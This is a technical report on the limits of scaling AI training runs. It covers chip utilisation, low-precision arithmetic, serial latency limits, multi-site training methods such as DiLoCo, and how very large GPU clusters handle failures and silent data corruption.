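Some figures come without any such details. The Information reported in 2026 that xAI's utilisation was about 11% across some 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. Digital Citizen's *xAI reportedly uses only a small part of its huge NVIDIA GPU* gives about 43% for Meta and 46% for Google, and adds that xAI hopes to reach 50%. If these numbers are comparable, reaching 50% would give xAI as much extra computing as buying 1.8 million more of the same chips at its current utilisation. The memo also makes the 56% implied by Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 look even less likely.

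### Fewer bits per number

Shorter numbers speed up training because the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so a chip has room for more circuits, and because each number takes up fewer bytes, so memory and links can carry more numbers. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), each halving of precision doubles the GB200's peak speed, making it four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, while the GB300 is six times as fast.

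Nvidia's 4-bit format loses precision because it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To cover a wider range, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 600, the factor is 100 and the smallest non-zero value becomes 50, so a number near 1 in the same block rounds to zero. Training can lose small but important corrections this way, and rounding errors that always fall in the same direction can accumulate.

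When Nvidia's researchers converted every linear layer (the layers that multiply matrices) to 4 bits, training failed to converge. They got it to work by keeping about 15% of these layers at higher precision and using a transformation that spreads unusually large values across a block. They also rounded gradients up or down at random, with 2.3 becoming 3 about 30% of the time and 2 otherwise, so that the errors average out.

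A 12-billion-parameter 4-bit model trained with these methods on 10 trillion tokens ended with a prediction error slightly more than 1.5% above that of an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit version, but did somewhat worse at programming.

Nvidia has since pretrained a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens using mostly 4-bit arithmetic (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). At three points, its researchers switched a copy of the model to 16 bits and continued training it. On average, the 4-bit model's error stayed within 0.4% of the copies'. This is good evidence that 4-bit pretraining works at scale, although the run used only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

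Quadrupling a chip's peak speed makes training less than four times faster, because matrix products take only part of the training time. If they take half of it at 8 bits, doubling their speed by going to 4 bits saves a quarter of the total. Sending shorter numbers between chips can save more, but the links may then become the limit. At 4 bits, a GB200 GPU performs about 11,000 operations for each byte its link can carry, nearly twice what DeepSeek's rule allows if the messages stay the same size. DeepSeek-V4 stores its experts' parameters in 4 bits, but for now this mainly saves memory, because its calculations combine them with 8-bit numbers, which is no faster on current chips than using 8 bits throughout.

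The industry has shortened the numbers its chips use from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, but it can't halve them many more times. A 2-bit number has at most four values and a 1-bit number two. The scale factors that groups of numbers share already add half a bit per number, and they don't shrink when the numbers do. In the National Academies' workshop record *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, attributes much of the past decade's improvement in AI chips to shorter numbers and more complex instructions. He describes both as "largely mined out", which carries some weight because Nvidia has an interest in promising steady progress. He expects the next gains to come from sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero.

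### Are the hardware gains used up?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for methods of running models in fewer bits, takes this argument much further. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving data, which takes steeply more resources as distance grows. Memory already takes up most of a chip's area. A chipmaker could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but memory could not supply them with data fast enough.

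According to Dettmers, GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. All gains since then have come from features that designers can add only once, such as high-bandwidth memory, circuits specialised for matrix products, and 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. He expected better design of whole racks to help only until 2026 or 2027. Improving models takes exponentially more computing, and better chips used to offset much of the cost. Without them, the cost grows exponentially too, so he expected scaling to last only one or two more years.

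Dan Fu, who leads kernel research at Together AI, replied a week later. His company sells computing, so it benefits if customers believe that more chips and better software will lead to further progress. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 achieve only about 20% utilisation, and that inference is often below 10%. He also argued that models lagged behind hardware, because developers had trained the models then available on older chips, and the effects of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to appear.

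At 20% utilisation, software could speed up a run at most fivefold (1 ÷ 0.2). No large run will reach 100%, because some waiting is unavoidable. Matching the 46% reported for Google would give a 2.3-fold speedup. Fu's 20% agrees with the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Behemoth at the 8-bit peak, so moving to 4-bit arithmetic would add a further gain. A GB300's 4-bit peak is three times its 8-bit peak, which raises the theoretical limit to 15-fold. Together AI expects "the next order of magnitude in performance" from designing software and hardware together, which would require most of both gains.

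The single-digit utilization figures for inference are weaker evidence that software can recover lost speed. By the roofline rule, a chip that generates tokens for few users has to run far below its peak, however good the software is. Serving more users per chip, shrinking the caches or using faster memory can help.

Utilisation has not clearly improved since the dispute. Beam reached 21% of its chips' 16-bit peak in November 2026, while DeepSeek-V3 had reached 33% two years earlier. Beam used only about 3.5% of its chips' 4-bit peak. Fu is right that there is plenty of room for improvement, but low utilisation on newer chips also fits Dettmers's point that arithmetic speed is improving faster than data movement. However, Beam was Reflection's first open-weight model, and an experienced team might have done better. Nvidia's engineers got 1,048 trillion operations a second per GPU when training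 DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s, and 368 trillion on H100s.

That 2.8-fold improvement is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPUs no longer improve. A GB200 uses about 1.4 times as much power as an H100, so work per watt roughly doubled. But Dettmers was writing about performance per dollar, and his claim is stronger on that measure. Each GPU in a GB200 joins two large dies where the H100 has one, so its peak performance is 2.5 times the H100's but only 25% higher per die.

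Nvidia's Rubin chips began reaching customers in the second half of 2026. Nvidia claims about 5 × 10^16 operations a second at 4 bits, five times the GB200's speed, while memory bandwidth rises only about 2.5-fold, to 20 terabytes a second. A program would then need about 2,500 operations per byte moved to or from memory to keep the chip busy at 4 bits, compared with 1,250 on the GB200. If Nvidia's claims hold up, Dettmers was wrong that the last significant generation had already arrived. But the imbalance he described is getting worse, because computing speed is growing faster than memory bandwidth. He did allow for better memory, and a 2.5-fold rise in bandwidth is a large gain for inference.

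Fu's point about the lag has held up well. At the workshop, Dally said that a new GPU generally takes one to two years to make an impact, and Beam came out on the previous GPU generation just as Rubin was arriving. If hardware progress stopped in 2027, models would probably keep benefiting from earlier progress until 2028 or 2029, though the lag isn't evidence that chips will keep improving.

Together AI also reports that AI models already help write fast GPU kernels under human guidance, but its summary does not quantify the gain. Such help could matter a good deal, because few specialists can write code like DeepSeek's, it takes them a long time, and each new generation of chips requires more of it.

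Developers can gain from higher utilisation only once, whoever writes the code. If compute for the largest training runs keeps growing about 4.5-fold a year, even the full fivefold gain would match only about 13 months of that growth, and a more realistic doubling would match five or six months.

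## How large can a single training run become?

A developer with enough money, chips and electricity would still face a limit in the training procedure. Training improves a model through a long series of updates to its parameters, each starting from the result of the one before. More chips can finish each update sooner, but they can't do the updates at the same time. On 2024 hardware, runs above roughly 2 × 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, would start to waste computing power because of this limit. Runs above roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP would be impossible.

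### The serial limit

The software processes training data in batches and updates the parameters once per batch:

**number of updates = training tokens ÷ batch size**

All the updates have to fit into the run:

**number of updates × shortest possible update ≤ length of the run**

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate the minimum time an update takes. They model a network as a stack of layers with two matrix multiplications each. Data passes forward through the layers to produce a prediction, then backward to produce the corrections, so an update takes four multiplications per layer, one after another. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, however small it is. About half of that is the time a chip needs to start and finish a multiplication, which they measured on Nvidia's A100, and the rest is an allowance for chips to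 exchange results.

A model with 100 layers therefore needs at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, per update. About 2.2 billion such updates fit in 90 days. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can process 8.6 × 10^15 tokens. A common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which here implies 430 trillion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the run uses about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The paper calls this limit the "latency wall" because adding chips can't make the run any larger.

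The same steps give a general rule:

**largest run ∝ (batch size × length of run ÷ (layers × delay per multiplication))²**

The square appears because a developer who can process twice as many tokens can also train a model twice as large. Squaring also magnifies errors in the inputs, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust the result only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030 put the latency limit on a single training run at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. It allowed nine months of training and batches of 60 million tokens, both of which raise the limit. But it also counted eight multiplications per layer and assumed longer delays, of about 14 microseconds within a server and 50 across a very large cluster, which lower it. The forecast's agreement with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate is only partly independent, since it used their measurement of the A100.

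Both estimates assume 20 tokens per parameter, but developers now often use far more because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. At 500 tokens per parameter, the 8.6 × 10^15 tokens in the example would train a model one twenty-fifth the size, and the wall would fall to about 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

In reinforcement learning, the time each attempt takes also limits how many updates a run can make. Many sites can generate attempts at once, but if each attempt takes an hour and every update waits for new ones, a 90-day run can make at most 2,160 updates. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by training the model on attempts that a slightly older version made.

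### How far can batches grow?

Larger batches would reduce the number of updates, but they stop helping beyond a certain size. Each batch gives an estimate of how to change the parameters. More data makes the estimate less noisy, and once it is accurate enough, extra data adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018:

**progress per update = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)**

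The noise scale is the batch size at which an update makes half the greatest possible progress. Doubling a batch from a tenth of the noise scale gives 83% more progress per update, so the extra arithmetic is nearly all useful. Doubling it from the noise scale gives 33% more, and doubling it from ten times the noise scale gives only 5% more. The critical batch size is the point where returns start to fall quickly.

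The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because a better model makes subtler errors that take more data to detect. How fast it rises matters a great deal, because the latency wall and the efficiency threshold both depend on the square of the batch size. In their baseline, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, which roughly offsets the effect of the extra layers in larger models. DeepSeek's researchers found in 2024 that it grew faster, with about the cube root of compute.

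DeepSeek-V3 was trained with larger batches than the baseline implies. The baseline formula gives about 26 million tokens for a model with its compute and sparsity, but DeepSeek used up to 63 million. If batches can stay 2.4 times as large as assumed, both limits rise nearly sixfold. This is only one run, though, and DeepSeek may have accepted some waste to finish sooner.

### Where efficiency starts to fall

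Long before a training run reaches its maximum size, chips spend more of their time idle until data arrives. When a developer spreads the same batch over more chips, each chip multiplies smaller matrices. Halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them eightfold but the data only fourfold, so the chip does less arithmetic per byte moved. On an H100 using 8-bit numbers, moving data to and from memory takes longer than the arithmetic when the sides fall below about 900. The links between chips impose a similar minimum size.

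Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs of different sizes and searched for the fastest way to divide each one among chips. They defined the limit as the size beyond which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For H100s, the limit was 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and 7 × 10^28 FLOP for sparse models such as mixtures of experts. The older A100 had higher limits, 3 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^29 FLOP, because Nvidia had since increased arithmetic speed more than memory and network speed.

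Runs can still grow past this threshold, but less efficiently. When bandwidth is the limit, utilisation falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips do about five times as much work.

The authors also simulated better hardware. NVLink, in the table below, is Nvidia's fast connection, which joined only eight H100s in a standard server.

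| Hardware | Threshold, dense models | Threshold, sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard H100 servers | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 7 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

Changes to the training method could raise the threshold as much. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that the threshold for dense models rises to 3 × 10^30 FLOP if batches can grow as fast as another 2024 study found. With DeepSeek's rule it rises to 3 × 10^33, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Using fewer, wider layers would also raise it, but there is little research on how much performance models would lose. Sparsity gives each expert a smaller share of the batch, so in the paper's simplified formula it raises the threshold only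 if batches can grow faster than the square root of the sparsity.

Hardware from 2025 and 2026 has probably raised the threshold. A GB200 rack joins 72 GPUs by NVLink, while an H100 server joins eight. Each GPU does 16-bit arithmetic 2.5 times faster than an H100, but its connection to other racks is no faster than the H100's, at 50 gigabytes a second. With these specifications, the paper's bandwidth formula gives a threshold of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP for dense models, ten times the H100 figure. Rubin could undo some of this gain. If it matches Nvidia's claims for arithmetic and memory speed, and racks stay the same size, the links between them would have to be about three times faster to keep the threshold where it is.

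The latency wall has probably moved less. According to Epoch AI, latency improved more slowly between 2017 and 2024 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, it will pass the H100 threshold in about two years and the GB200 threshold in about three and a half. Power is a more immediate problem. On GB200s at 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 7.5 GW, five times what the New Carlisle site can supply. A run at the latency wall would need 7,500 GW, about 16 times the average electricity use of the United States. More efficient chips will lower these figures, but not enough to make the latency wall a practical concern this decade.

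### One run, many sites

A developer that can't get several gigawatts of power in one place could spread a training run over several sites. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each site processes a different part of the same batch and the sites average their gradients over optical fibre before each update. This is mathematically equivalent to training at one site, so it doesn't make the model worse, but exchanging the gradients takes time.

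Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run based on this principle. It would place data centres beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and connect them with a 4,800 km ring of fibre. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs in GB200 racks. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, enough to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

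The design uses a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, extrapolated from published results, which gives 1.8 million updates of 4.8 seconds each. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients amount to about 1.15 × 10^15 bits, and a connection carrying 6 × 10^15 bits a second sends them in 190 milliseconds. Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring, so each exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, or less than 5% of the time for an update, even if none of it overlaps with computation.

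The connection would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But the network would cost an estimated $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of the buildings, and the racks would cost another $150 billion. Distance limits the size of a training run less than bandwidth does. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI calculated that even an 11,000 km loop would allow a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, whereas connections limited to the capacity of a single network switch of the time would limit it to 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

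The weakest assumption is the batch size, which is about 17 times DeepSeek-V3's. With DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens, each update would have to take only 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange after each one would make the run 80% longer. Tripling the bandwidth would reduce that to about 32%, but the network ports at the smallest site could handle little more than that bandwidth. Overlapping the exchange with computation would help, but the plan has much less room for delay if batches can't grow as expected.

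### Synchronising less often

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, avoids most of the traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of updates, often dozens, and then sends the total change in its parameters. The software averages the changes from all sites and applies the result to a shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site then continues from the shared model.

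Synchronising every 30 updates cuts the traffic 30-fold. In the 10 GW design, a connection with MAREA's capacity would then be enough. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times to steady the traffic, and lets training continue while the data travels.

But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as the trade-off for communicating less. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the effect by training models of different sizes with one to eight copies, synchronising every 30 updates. The table gives the change in prediction error compared with ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

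| Model size | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow. Based on how error fell with model size in the same experiments, making up the 1.1% penalty at 2.4 billion parameters would take roughly a quarter more compute. In later runs with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo beat ordinary training, as predicted, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

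That comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage. DiLoCo beats ordinary training even with one copy of the model, when there is no communication to save, because its extra momentum step helps on its own. A developer with a single site could use that step too. Compared with single-copy DiLoCo, training the 2.4-billion-parameter model as two copies raises its error by about 0.3%, and using eight copies raises it by 1.5%.

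*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes the need for sites to keep pace with one another. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. The main benefit is that one site's failure doesn't stop the others, but the method also uses about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The team tested it with eight groups of chips:

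| Test | Size | Result against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models | 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters | Comparable at each size |
| Mixtures of experts | 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters | Comparable at both sizes |
| Longer run on 1 trillion tokens | 5 billion parameters | 69.8 against 70.1 on text tests, 58.8 against 58.7 on image tests |

The software can also add sites temporarily, for example when they have spare capacity at night. A run that used four times the usual number of groups for half of its computation took 62% of its normal time, compared with 80% for ordinary training under the same conditions.

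Other researchers are trying to reduce communication further. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact average with approximate mixing, so chips wait less, and its results are comparable or nearly identical to DiLoCo's. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a 1,000 km link and found that sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 let the link carry three times as many values and raised the final error by about 0.4%. Training also tolerated the loss of 2% of the exchanges. However, the main test model had only 22,000 parameters.

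All of these experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs. The 5-billion-parameter run used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, some 30,000 times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The trend with size is encouraging, but even a small loss of quality would be expensive in a run that costs billions of dollars. If fibre adds less than 1% to construction costs, a developer that can lay it has little reason to accept that risk to save bandwidth. DiLoCo is more attractive where fast connections are unavailable, sites are unreliable or batches are too small for constant synchronisation. It doesn't remove the serial limit, because each site still makes its own updates one after another, but Charles and colleagues found that it works well with larger batches, which would raise the limit.

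### What developers do across sites

Google has publicly gone furthest in splitting training between sites, and Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. The first Gemini model used more than one data centre, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unknown. For Gemini 2.5, Google split each batch between buildings close together, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia tested a similar method in May 2025, training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

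Microsoft is building for longer distances. It says its network of large AI data centres will allow training across "multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions" (Azure is its cloud service). Transformer quotes Patel as saying that the company has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes Microsoft and Google as building linked sites of around a gigawatt each, so a 10 GW run could be split across ten of them. These accounts do not include utilisation figures for a leading model trained over hundreds of kilometres, so the efficiency of the approach at full scale still has to be estimated.

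Epoch AI expects developers to build the largest single sites they can power before they spread a run over distant ones. Using several sites adds connections that can fail, complicates the software and requires permits from more authorities. A single campus also lets developers adopt future training methods that need heavier communication. However, utilities prefer smaller contracts in different places, and above 10 GW Epoch AI thinks developers will choose several sites.

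OpenAI's Abilene site alone could probably have powered the training of GPT-6 Astra. The power capacity of the largest single site has been growing about as fast as EPRI and Epoch AI expect the power demand of the largest training runs to grow. If both trends continue, a developer willing to devote most of a leading site to one run could avoid splitting training across distant sites for several more years.

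## What keeps a very large cluster running?

A run that fits on one site still needs tens of thousands of chips to work in sync, and one failure can stop them all. As clusters grow, failures become more frequent and restarts take longer, so without good orchestration, a large enough cluster could spend most of its time recovering.

### How often something breaks

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on that model family, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. About 78% had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. That is one interruption every 3.1 hours, or one for every 51,000 hours of running by a single GPU, which is nearly six years. The interval shrinks in proportion to the size of the cluster:

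**time between failures = GPU-hours per failure ÷ number of GPUs**

At Llama 3's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every half hour, and a cluster of a million would have one every three minutes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from Meta. It reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, which is a lower rate than Llama 3's if each server holds eight GPUs. But it also estimates a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which is a higher rate than Llama 3's.

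| Basis | GPU-hours per failure | 100,000 GPUs | 1 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 51,000 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 83,000 | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 18 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

### Placing the job and finding the culprit

Messages take longer to cross a big cluster than a small one. In Meta's network, the delay between GPUs in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack. The scheduler therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one building, so only the gradients exchanged between copies have to travel further.

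Google's older TPU clusters could start a 128-chip job only when 128 neighbouring chips were free. Since 2021 its clusters have used optical switches, which redirect light between fibres with tiny mirrors. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that the scheduler can now join free blocks of 64 chips from anywhere in the machine. The newest version has 144 blocks. Four jobs of 2,048 chips use 128 of them, and the switches can swap in the other 16 when blocks fail.

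Crashes usually leave an error message, but hangs and slowdowns are harder to trace because all the chips stop or slow down together. Meta's software looks for the exchange of data that is holding up the job, then for the GPU that has not joined it. Engineers tested the software by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. To find a slow GPU, the software looks for the one that spends the least time in exchanges, since the last GPU to join never has to wait for the others.

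Slow chips can waste more training time than failed ones. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a study in which network faults and competing background programs slowed training by about 35%. A 35% slowdown lasting 72 minutes would waste about 25 minutes of work, so a ten-minute restart that removed it would be worthwhile.

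ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, prefers removing suspect machines quickly to diagnosing the fault exactly. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes software that sometimes removes a whole group of eight machines when only one or two are faulty. The company loses the use of six or seven healthy machines for a while, but the rest of a 9,600-GPU job resumes sooner.

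### Why whole-job restarts stop working

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a run needs to resume, including the parameters and its place in the training data. After a failure, the job goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work since then. Frequent saving wastes time on saves, and infrequent saving wastes time on repeated work. On average a failure comes halfway between two saves, so the share of time lost is roughly

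**save time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × time between failures)**

The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the checkpoint rule:

**best interval = √(2 × save time × time between failures)**

Suppose that a save takes one minute and a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 30 minutes. The best interval between saves is √60, or 7.7 minutes. Saving then takes 13% of the time and repeating lost work takes another 13%. Restarting adds to this, and took up to ten minutes at this scale in Meta's experiments. If restarting took ten of every 30 minutes, the run would make progress less than half the time.

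At a million chips, with a failure every three minutes, the rule gives an interval of about 2.4 minutes and a loss of around 80%, though it is only approximate when failures are this frequent. If a restart takes ten minutes and failures strike at random, only about 4% of restarts would finish before the next failure.

Restarts also get slower as clusters grow. Meta's software takes 17 seconds to connect 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds to connect 98,000. Finding replacement machines can take five minutes if none are standing by. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one, because the software has to load data and prepare its programs again.

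### Recovering without stopping everything

One remedy is to save to memory instead of remote storage. ByteDance's system copies each machine's share of the model's state into that machine's ordinary memory and another machine's, at times when the network would otherwise be idle. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, this cut the pause for each save from 13 seconds to 0.02. With a pause that short, the best interval under the checkpoint rule is a single step, and saving that often slows training by less than 0.9%. If steps take 20 seconds, a failure destroys about ten seconds of work on average, compared with nearly four minutes for the one-minute save above.

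*PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on replacing machines during a run, points out that a copy in memory is useless if the machine holding it has died. To guard against this, ByteDance puts the second copy outside the groups of machines that it might remove together.

Spare machines shorten the next part of the restart. ByteDance keeps them switched on, tested and loaded with software. Using a model of past failures, it estimates that four spares for 1,024 machines should be enough 99% of the time. Restarts with these spares were up to 10.9 times faster than putting the whole job back in the queue. Engineers also interrupt runs to change code or data, and these stops made up 17% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted. The system holds non-urgent changes until the next failure, which avoids a separate restart.

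Even fast restarts add up when failures are frequent. *Leto* (2026), which describes another recovery system, calculates that a job on 131,072 GPUs that fails every 14 minutes and loses 88 seconds each time would lose about 10.6% of its time.

The largest runs therefore continue with fewer chips while the failed part recovers. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several clusters of 8,960 TPUs, and hardware failed several times an hour. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, says each interruption lost tens of seconds, after which training continued at about 97% of full speed. Waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more.

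Salpekar and colleagues tried a similar method on 98,000 GPUs, with 12 copies of a model on 8,192 GPUs each. When a GPU fails, its copy stops and the other 11 keep training. The failed copy later loads the current state from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero to its first update. The gradient exchange then gives it the same parameters as the others, so it can rejoin without repeating the steps it missed.

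They calculate that this raises useful time from 44% to 80%. Out of every 18 minutes, the whole cluster trains for eight, 11 of the 12 copies train for seven and everything stalls for three:

**(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%**

The stalls in the actual test were longer, at about three minutes when the copy failed and another 100 seconds when it rejoined. With stalls that long, useful time would be about 72%. Meta traced 90 seconds of the delay to a software bug and a feature that smooths changes in power use. It found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test. The benefit also depends on the failure rate. If failures came every 50 minutes, as the record of Meta's 32,000-GPU job implies, useful time would be about 80% with whole-job restarts and about 93% with the new method.

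A simulation in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives some idea of what happens at a million chips. It assumes that each chip fails once a year, about six times as often as in the Llama 3 run, so a simulated cluster of 150,000 chips has one failure every three and a half minutes on average. It also assumes that reconfiguring the cluster takes only tens of seconds.

| Method | Useful time, failure every 3.5 minutes | Useful time, failure every 13 seconds |
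|---|---|---|
| Restart the whole job | 72% | 18% |
| Continue with fewer chips | 88% | 40% |
| Eight loosely connected groups | 98% | 80% |

By this estimate, even restarting the whole job after each failure could work on a million chips as reliable as Llama 3's, if each restart took well under a minute. Nobody has shown restarts that fast at close to that scale.

Another approach is to also give each part of the cluster some of its neighbours' work, so that no part of the work is missing when a machine fails. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated this for up to 600,000 GPUs and found that it cut training time by 40–50% compared with ordinary duplication. The method still does two to three times as much computing as a run without redundancy, which is hard to justify if a run can simply continue with fewer chips.

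### Useful time in real runs

The runs that developers reported between 2024 and 2026 lost far less time than the projections for 100,000 chips suggest, partly because they were smaller:

| Run | Chips | Useful time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 GPUs | over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month run (2025) | 9,600 GPUs | up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | several clusters of 8,960 TPUs | 93% |
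| Meta's recurring job (2026) | about 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% |

The definitions differ somewhat. The Gemini figure is the share of time the chips spent computing, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or work that engineers later undid. Excluding those steps, useful time was about 89%. None of these percentages accounts for the time chips ordinarily spend waiting for data, which keeps utilisation low even when nothing has failed.

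### Errors without a warning

Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong results, which engineers call silent data corruption. Because the copies of a model average their gradients, one wrong result can spread to all of them at the next update.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, reports 18 such incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or one per 1.9 million. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 19 hours. These incidents are much rarer than crashes, but their causes take longer to find. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, seven machines caused 37 interruptions through numerical errors, and some investigations took days. In one case, the only sign was a sudden jump in 32 of the model's two trillion parameters.

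When a training run goes wrong, engineers often suspect their own code first. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance team that ran the same training job ten times from the same checkpoint. The prediction error jumped in six of the runs, at a different point each time. A software bug would normally cause the jump at the same point, so the team looked for a defective GPU and found one.

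Testing chips before use doesn't rule out silent faults. Standard stress tests missed over 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs, because many faults appear only with particular data. Of the silent faults the company confirmed, only a quarter showed up in tests before the GPUs entered service, while 40% appeared about a year later. Chips that are healthy at the start of a run can therefore develop faults as they age.

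The most reliable check is to repeat a calculation and compare the results. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google's software repeated any step that looked suspicious, about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware error. It usually found the faulty chip within minutes, compared with hours in earlier runs. Google's newest TPUs also repeat a random sample of operations when their circuits would otherwise be idle. The ByteDance detection system that Lei and colleagues describe slows training by 0.86%.

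*TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some undetected errors fade as training continues, while others distort later updates and do lasting damage. The size of the initial disturbance is a poor predictor of which will happen. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found that recomputing the latest step was effective when they detected a harmful error, but their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

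### Why reinforcement learning is harder to schedule

Pretraining repeats nearly the same step for months, so engineers can balance the work among chips in advance. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. According to *DORA* (2026), the next step in synchronous training can't begin until every attempt in the current one is complete. The paper describes a system for avoiding this wait.

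Attempts vary in length, from a short calculation to an hour of programming. Suppose a batch of attempts starts together, the average attempt takes 6 minutes, the longest takes 30, and scoring and updating take another 6. Each round lasts 36 minutes, but the average chip works for only about 12 of them, so the chips are idle two-thirds of the time. Removing the wait could speed up training threefold at most. The real gain would be smaller because a chip generates each attempt faster when it has fewer left.

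Generation and updates also compete for chips, though generation depends mainly on memory speed and updates depend more on arithmetic. A developer can switch all the chips back and forth between the two jobs, which takes time, or give each job its own share. A fixed split works only while the jobs stay in balance. If the model learns to write longer answers, generation slows down and the chips reserved for updates run out of answers to process.

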